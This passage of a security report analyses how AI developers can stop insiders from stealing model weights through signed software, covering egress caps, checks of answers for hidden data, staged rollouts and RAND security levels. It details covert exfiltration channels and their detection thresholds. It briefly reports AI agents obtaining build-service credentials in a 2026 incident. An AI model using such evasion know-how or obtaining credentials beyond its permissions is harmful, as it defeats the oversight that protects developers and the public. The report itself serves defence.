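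The standard instead covers a network that has no outside connection and serves a company's own work, such as automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output further by removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only combined results. If the invented developer ran 100 hosts for internal research and nine-tenths of their tokens were reasoning, the remaining text would need 1.6 Mb/s, and stealing 1 TB at that rate would take 58 days.

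Such a low cap is inconvenient. Each enclave must be in a single facility, enclaves may not connect directly to one another, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across distant sites infeasible. The cap would affect inference less, because it applies only to data leaving the enclave, while new images and weights go in.

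### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems, along with more than 100 other security controls for its model Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is stealing weights. In the accompanying report, Anthropic calls the bandwidth controls more experimental than the others, many of which follow established practice. Introducing them forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it was very difficult to steal weights before being detected, and saw them as a step towards networks with no outside connection.

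In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the controls make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, not that they prevent it. The company's protections do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That probably includes many of the people who maintain inference hosts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company's next report still lists egress limits among ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. An outside assessor would have to ask Anthropic what the limits are and which devices enforce them.

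According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon.

### Allowed destinations

A gateway at the edge of the zone can also block traffic to any address not on an approved list. An inference host needs to reach only a few destinations, such as the servers that pass answers to customers, the key service and the system that collects logs. This block would stop a harmful image from uploading the weights directly to a thief's server.

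Traffic to every permitted destination has to count towards the outbound total. If each host may send 10 kb/s of logs, 5,000 hosts can send 50 Mb/s, enough to move 1 TB to the log system in less than two days. An accomplice with access to that system could then copy the data out under looser limits. The developer also needs to notice when a change to its network opens a new path. Anthropic runs automatic tests to check that machines barred from exchanging traffic still can't.

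The developer has to keep customers on the list of permitted destinations, so a thief could open customer accounts and have the harmful software hide pieces of the weights in the wording of the responses sent to them.

### Checking answers for hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for such hidden data. A model normally chooses each token at random from the likely ones, using random numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a second server can repeat the calculation and check whether the host sent the correct token. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which occasionally changes a token even on an uncompromised host. A thief can hide only a little data among these differences.

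On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. For the invented developer, this would increase the time needed from 2.8 hours to at least 23 days. The result holds only if the second server is uncompromised, nobody can alter the log of answers and seeds, and the thief cannot predict which randomly chosen answers will be checked. The second server needs software from a separate build pipeline, because if it ran the same host image, it could repeat the harmful choices and find nothing wrong.

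Setting the alarm is difficult because harmless differences are common. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one, depending on the model. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many answers. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's rule classed as dangerous, it went off on at least 98 percent of harmless streams of 250 answers.

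Their own method adds up weak evidence instead. In simplified form, the evidence starts at 1, and after each answer a program multiplies it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a normal one halves it. The alarm goes off at 200, which four suspicious answers in a row would exceed. As long as harmless traffic behaves as it did during calibration, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. False alarms must be rare because an alarm cuts off customers.

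The method caught every simulated thief who did not know the random numbers, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew them could send data only where two tokens were almost tied. On one model, such a leak of about 0.03 bits per token went undetected through all 250 test answers. Harmful serving software would normally have access to the random numbers because it uses them to choose tokens. At 0.03 bits per token, the hypothetical developer's fleet would leak 1 TB in about four months, or in 12 days with tenfold compression. Longer monitoring might catch such a leak.

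Small secrets are much harder to protect. The key that decrypts the weights is typically 256 bits long, and one host could leak it at that rate in about two seconds. Anyone who already had a copy of the encrypted weights could then decrypt them. The developer should therefore keep the encrypted weights behind the same cap as the hosts.

A new image can also change how often harmless differences occur if it changes the serving software. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say the monitor may then need recalibrating, which they do with trusted traffic. If the developer calibrated it on answers from a harmful image, the monitor could treat the leak as normal. Engineers should have to explain any increase in the rate of differences over the previous image before accepting the new calibration.

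Anthropic has a prototype of a related check. It runs on production inference and tests whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

### Rolling out more slowly than detection

Only hosts that run the harmful image can leak the weights, so a staged rollout limits the loss much as a lower bandwidth cap does. AWS releases Nitro updates in waves, mainly to catch faults. The hypothetical developer can plan for theft by counting host-days. At 1 Mb/s, one host can send 10.8 GB a day, so sending the whole model would take 93 host-days.

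A first stage of 1 percent of the fleet for two days is 50 hosts and 100 host-days, enough to expose all the weights before the second stage starts. Ten hosts for three days would expose about a third of them. If the thief could compress the weights tenfold, the limit would fall to about nine host-days. Ten hosts would then be too many, but two hosts for three days would stay below the limit.

A small first stage is useful only if someone would probably detect the theft before it ends. The gateway can compare hosts running the new image with hosts running the old one on similar requests. A host that used its full 1 Mb/s would send about six times as much as the other hosts, which a program could detect within minutes. A thief who kept to the normal volume would have to hide the data in answers, which the second server could check.

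However, a harmful program could get through a staged rollout by behaving normally until it was running on every host. A cap of 1 Mb/s per host would then allow the 27-minute theft. A cap of 1 Gb/s on the total would give the developer 2.2 hours to respond, or 13 minutes if the thief had compressed the weights. A person might not respond that quickly, so the gateway should cut off traffic automatically when it exceeds what the recorded answers can account for.

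Slower rollouts also delay improvements. With three releases a week and a three-day first stage, several new images would be in testing at once, and each would need its own hosts and comparison. Combining the three releases into one weekly release would be simpler. An urgent security fix could skip the first stage if both groups of log watchers had examined it.

### Splitting the weights across hosts

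The invented developer could split each copy of the weights across eight hosts, with 125 GB on each, instead of keeping a complete copy on every host, and encrypt each part with its own key. If the first stage of a rollout included only hosts that held the same part, a harmful image in that stage could send out at most an eighth of the model. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

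Splitting the weights across eight hosts no longer helps once the image reaches every host. It also slows the service, because the hosts must exchange intermediate results for every token, and it requires old and new images to work together during the rollout. Splitting makes more sense for a model that is already too large for one host.

Brown and colleagues tested another way to make copies differ. They hid a mark in the weights that records where and when the developer installed them. The mark survived further training, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Investigators could use the mark to identify which hosts a thief had used, but it would not reduce the loss from the theft.

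### Who can remove the cap

If the host's own kernel enforces the cap on outbound data, whoever gets a harmful image signed can leave the cap out. Moving the cap to a gateway is not enough if the gateway's software comes from the same pipeline, because the same people could get a version without the cap signed.

| What the developer separates | What this stops | What remains possible | Illustrative cost |
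|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: gateways outside the hosts | A host image that removes its own cap | The same signers approve a harmful gateway image | $1 million for 20 gateways |
| Keys: gateways reject software signed with the host-image key | Host-image signers changing the gateway's software | An administrator of both systems raises the limit | $200,000 for another HSM and key ceremony |
| Staff: another team writes, builds and runs the gateway's software | One insider controlling both the image and the cap | The two teams collude, or a supplier's employee interferes | $2.4 million a year for six engineers |

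All three together would cost $3.6 million in the first year, about half a percent of the $700 million the developer spends renting accelerators. If the developer could afford only one at first, it should start with the hardware, because separate keys and staff achieve little while the host enforces its own cap.

The gateway can be a simple device. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that enforcing limits of this type requires measuring only the amount and rate of traffic, not its content. The part that enforces the cap therefore never has to read customers' answers and should rarely need an update. The developer could even use a network link that physically can't carry more than 1 Gb/s. No software update could raise that limit, but someone would have to visit the data centre whenever legitimate traffic outgrew it.

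For connections between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers. The developer could also put two limiting devices from different suppliers in series. The lower of the two limits would apply, so an employee of one supplier could not remove the cap alone.

The best place for these devices is where all traffic has to pass. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes external monitoring of AI clusters at the link between the data centre and the outside world, rather than at individual servers or accelerators. The hypothetical developer rents its hosts, so the cloud provider would have to put them in a separate area and route every cable through the gateways. This includes the management network's cables, because a board management controller that can read a host's memory could otherwise send the weights out over an uncapped connection.

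## Testing the pipeline and judging claims

A developer can have a written policy for every control described so far and still run a system that lacks some of those controls. For example, Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. An assessor, whether an outside auditor or a separate team inside the company, therefore has to test the running system as well as read about it.

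### What to ask for

The assessor can start by comparing the inventory of the host image with what a running host reports. If the host has a driver or firmware that is missing from the inventory, the developer does not know everything that can read its weights.

The assessor also needs a list of everyone who can change each policy, including the review rules, the expected provenance values, the key service's approved hashes and the gateways' limits. The list should come from the systems' own permission records, because managers may have forgotten old exceptions, and it should include people who could give themselves access. Suppose the invented developer names six people who can edit the approved hashes, but 11 others can add members to the group that holds this permission. The list should then have 17 names. These figures, like the developer's others below, are illustrative.

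Third, the assessor can ask for the log of every override in the past year, including skipped reviews, emergency deployments, accepted build mismatches and raised egress limits. An empty log may mean nobody used an override, or that the logging is broken. To find out, the assessor can watch an engineer use each override on a test host and check that an entry appears and the right people receive an alert.

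### Tracing a running host back to its source

The most informative check starts with a host that is serving customers. The assessor should choose it at random, so that the developer cannot prepare it in advance, and then follow the records backwards:

1. Request a fresh attestation report and read the hash of the image.
2. Find the hash in the transparency log and match the entry to a planned release.
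3. Find the signing request and the names of the people who approved it.
4. Compare the hash with the signed statements from both builders.
5. Read the source revision from the provenance and check the branch, builder and settings.
6. Confirm that two different people agreed to that revision, and to every change since the last release the assessor traced.

If a step fails, the override log should contain the reason. Assessors can usually trace suppliers' firmware only as far as the supplier's signature, and they should record that as a gap. Some supplier claims can still be tested. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking that the host cannot read protected memory, that the accelerator's signed reports are valid and that it rejects unsigned firmware.

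If 5 percent of the developer's 5,000 hosts were running something unapproved, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But a thief needs only one host, and the same sample would include that host 1.2 percent of the time. Sampling is a good way to find out whether the records are complete, but a program has to check every host to find a single altered one. RAND recommends frequent checks of this kind, comparing hosts against a "gold image", a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the security of the weights.

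SLSA divides the work similarly. Experts examine a few platforms by hand, and programs then verify the many files those platforms produce. The hypothetical developer's assessor could spend several weeks on the two builders and the key service, and leave most of the 156 images a year to automatic checks.

### A drill in which a key is revoked

The developer should also practise responding to the theft of a signing key. Without warning, the assessor declares one image-signing key stolen. The custodians must then meet, certify a new key and sign a clean image with it. The key service must stop accepting images that depend on the old key, and every host must restart. If the invented developer restarts 100 hosts at a time and each group takes 20 minutes, the restarts alone take nearly 17 hours.

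The assessor measures the time until the last host has moved to the new key, then tries to start a test host with an image signed by the old key. Repeating that test a week later on machines that were switched off during the drill can catch any that missed the update.

A drill can cause an outage, so the first one should involve only a small group of hosts. Avoiding drills is riskier, as Microsoft found after it stopped replacing its token-signing keys.

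### Seeded tests

Records can show that a reviewer approved a change but not whether the reviewer would have noticed a harmful one. In a seeded test, a small team submits harmless changes that resemble sabotage and counts how many get through. One change might send a fixed, meaningless message to an address the developer owns. Another might add a library that does nothing, or an unused entry to a list of permitted addresses.

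The test team needs controls because it has permission to submit suspicious code. Before each test, two of its members should record the exact change in a sealed list held by another department, so that an insider who is caught can't pretend to have been running a test. The signing service should reject every revision on the list, so that a change the reviewers miss never reaches a host. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. Secret testing can cause a lot of anger, as the University of Minnesota's experiment on Linux reviewers did, and expecting a test may also make people read more carefully.

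Good results can be misleading if the number of tests is small. Suppose reviewers miss a fraction p of such changes, independently each time. The probability that they catch all n of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 10 percent and n = 30, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. Thirty catches out of 30 would therefore be surprising if the miss rate were 10 percent, but not if it were 5 percent, when the same result would occur 21 percent of the time. The usual way to report this is an upper limit at 95 percent confidence, which is the value of p that makes the result only 5 percent likely:

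p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Seeded changes | Upper limit on the miss rate if reviewers miss none | Upper limit if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A developer that wants to claim a miss rate below 1 percent therefore needs about 300 tests without a miss. If each test takes four hours to write and half an hour to review, running 300 a year takes 1,350 hours, less than one full-time job. That is about six seeded changes a week, which would not stand out among the roughly 3,000 changes the invented developer's authors submit weekly.

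The limit applies only to changes like the ones in the test. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers missed one kind of flaw more than twice as often as the other, so an average over both would have been a poor estimate for either. If the developer divides its 300 tests equally among five kinds of sabotage, it has 60 of each, and a perfect score for one kind rules out only miss rates above about 5 percent. A real insider may also be more inventive than the test team. An AI reviewer needs a separate count, which should start again whenever the developer changes the model.

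These statistics describe people, who may catch a change one day and miss it another. An admission check or a key service normally gives the same answer each time, so the assessor learns little more from 300 identical tests than from one. Automatic checks need varied tests, such as an image from a personal branch, an image whose hash differs between the builders, an old image below the minimum version, an unlogged image and a host in debug mode. The developer should run the full set again after every update to the checking software.

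The assessor also has to test each check separately. If reviewers stop every seeded change, none reaches the key service, and nobody learns whether it works. RAND calls for independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. Its testers examine each layer separately, and one failed layer counts as a failure of the whole system. To test the key service, the assessor could use hosts that hold random numbers in place of the weights, and give them an image that has skipped every earlier check.

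RAND's more demanding tests simulate an attacker who is already inside. An outside team receives employee credentials, the system's design and its source code. At a higher security level, a program inside the protected area repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address, while human testers look for less obvious ways out.

### RAND's five security levels

An assessor needs a standard for judging the results, and the most widely used is the five security levels in RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop and lists measures that would probably be enough to stop them. The table shows the measures most relevant to insiders and software.

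| Level | Attackers it should stop | Insiders | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access limited by role | Check a program's reputation before adopting it |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Not part of the threat model | Follow a secure development framework |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Two people approve every update to sensitive code | Track all installed software and compare critical programs with the gold image |
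| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | At least 24 hours for colleagues to object to a change in the code that handles weights | SLSA Level 3 for all software, and only approved programs may run |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone | Build software internally or get it from an extremely reliable source |

The Level 2 framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft revision, describes its contents as high-level practices, so following it is weak evidence about whether one engineer could ship a harmful image.

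Level 3 is the first level that covers this report's insiders. RAND considers it critical that nobody can get around the level's two-person rule by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting a known flaw. Level 3 also allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

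RAND does not ask for SLSA's build protections until Level 4. A developer could therefore meet much of the Level 3 list while a single build-platform administrator could still alter an image after review. Signed code near the weights is also a Level 4 measure. At that level, the weights should be readable only inside protected hardware that runs specified, audited and signed code and releases only the model's answers.

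When RAND wrote its study, SLSA graded only builds, and RAND warned that Level 3 did not prevent tampering with the source. An assessor can now be more precise and ask for evidence of Level 3 on the Build track and Level 4 on the Source track. RAND also recommended that the developer verify every dependency separately. It expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies.

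RAND describes its lists as a rough calibration tool, not a standard, so no company can formally pass Level 3. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief can choose the weakest route. In 2024 RAND judged that Level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines a newer RAND scale, with five levels for protecting the techniques used to build models. These levels parallel the ones for weights, so the two scales could be confused. An assessor should ask which scale a claim refers to, because a company might reasonably be at Level 4 for its weights and Level 2 for its techniques.

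### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is the most detailed attempt to turn RAND's top security level into requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include security staff from leading AI companies, released version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to a US government catalogue of security controls. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard is mainly meant for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and could keep its best models on an internal network.

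Three of its rules apply directly to the route through signed software. Two people must authorise privileged operations on protected models, machines with access to the weights may run only approved, tested and signed software, and nobody may use an interactive coding environment on those machines.

These rules would stop an engineer from typing a command that copies the weights, and would make it much harder to install an unsigned program. They are less specific about how harmful code might get a valid signature. The draft has no separate control for source review or build provenance. The control it cites for required software testing adds guidance on counterfeit parts, the origin of components, configuration settings and physical inspection. Those tests are unlikely to find a backdoor that a trusted engineer wrote into serving software. A developer that followed the draft would still need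 something like SLSA for the steps before signing.

Version 0.1 focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues leave a full mapping to existing government requirements for later versions, along with measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI. They also leave open how low to set the exfiltration limit, whether accelerators with the necessary features will be available in time, and whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

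The draft lets a company's own security chief certify that its facilities comply, and the researchers leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The same doubt applies to software, because a security chief who reports to the executives waiting for a release has an obvious reason to accept weak evidence. An outside assessor therefore seems essential at this level.

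### What the developers have published

Company statements are hard to compare because they cover different things. The table lists published controls relevant to signed software and the limits of each statement.

| Company | What it has published | Where the statement stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-party authorisation for access to weights, and a rule that employees' computers run only approved programs (2025) | Its protections do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders" (2026) |
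| OpenAI | Approval from more than one person to merge code into a deployment branch (2024) | The statement concerns research infrastructure, not inference hosts |
| Google | Code review by a second engineer, verifiable builds and a check before jobs run (2024) | Some services have exceptions, and machine-learning experiments follow other, undisclosed controls |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security roughly matching RAND's Levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do (2025) | A recommended level is a target, not a report of what the company has achieved |

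Anthropic is unusually clear that its security aim excludes sophisticated insiders. RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic's aim is narrower in this respect. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and an assessor should ask whether "access" includes the ability to ship software to those systems. If it does, the exclusion could apply to most of the people who write, build and sign the host image.

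Two-party authorisation for access to weights is different from two-party review of code. Authorisation stops an engineer from opening the weights alone, but not from changing a program that already has permission to read them. Anthropic also announced stricter management of software changes in 2025, but did not give enough detail to show whether one person could bypass it.

Google has published the most about the path from source to running job, but mainly to explain how it protects users' data.

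None of these statements includes the figures an assessor would most want, such as the number of people who can change the signing rules, the number of overrides in a year or the results of seeded tests. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a list of administrators would help an attacker. They could still publish totals, or let an auditor confirm them.

### What outsiders have found

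There is little outside evidence about security at the leading developers, and the most recent is unfavourable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's Level 3. That would keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

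RAND's protection against insiders begins at Level 3, so a company just below that level may lack it. But the sources are anonymous, and a single level summarises every digital and physical route to the weights, so the rating does not show whether either company's build pipeline is strong or weak.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is more specific evidence. The company said in 2024 that it restricted access to the automated systems that build its research infrastructure. Two years later, its own agents obtained credentials for a service that automates builds. The incident shows that the restrictions around the pipeline could fail, though not that anyone merged code without approval. METR's investigation did not cover the credentials part of the attack, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

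In separate formal reviews of related systems, NCC Group examined Google's service for private AI requests and the design of AWS's Nitro System. Neither review covered whether a developer's own engineers could steal its weights through a signed image.

### Cost and research speed

RAND's experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about Levels 4 and 5. The most controversial measures were those expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts said weights can be secure only if at most a few dozen people are authorised to access them. Others called that limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A few thought the Level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

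The objection is strongest for research. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give users full access to the weights, which breaks its Level 3 rules. Under the SL5 Standard, a researcher trying a new measurement on a protected model would have to get the code tested and signed first.

RAND replies that safer interfaces can preserve much of this freedom. In one of its examples, approved researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but each may take out only 1 GB of results a month. With at most 50 accounts, the researchers would need 20 months to take out the hypothetical developer's 1 TB of weights even if they all conspired, or two months if they could compress the weights tenfold. This is much more convenient than signing every experiment, but it works only if the researchers' code cannot change the output limit.

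Thiergart and colleagues accept slower work near the weights and try to keep work fast elsewhere. Code that humans have not fully reviewed, including AI-written experiments, may run in confined environments on the wider internal network. Less sensitive models can run there too. How much time this saves depends on how many experiments need the most capable model, which outsiders cannot easily estimate.

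The delay for inference hosts looks modest, since RAND's 24-hour wait, like the one for log entries, would still allow three releases a week. The developer should therefore apply the strict rules to inference first and use the experience to design rules for research.

A company may still fear that being careful will make it lose to careless rivals. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force proposes preparing early without taking on the full burden at once. Its goal is to let companies switch on the highest security level within three to six months of deciding to. The Task Force also expects that, on the present path, AI research will probably be automated before any company reaches that level. The option helps only if companies use it in time, and competition will still discourage them from doing so.

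Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) therefore argue, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, that the US government should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Common requirements would put careful companies at less of a disadvantage, provided that assessors tested the running systems rather than just collecting policies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think some of the strictest measures for protecting techniques may be impossible without government help. They advise companies that may need those measures to start planning now for the ones that take longest to put in place, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.
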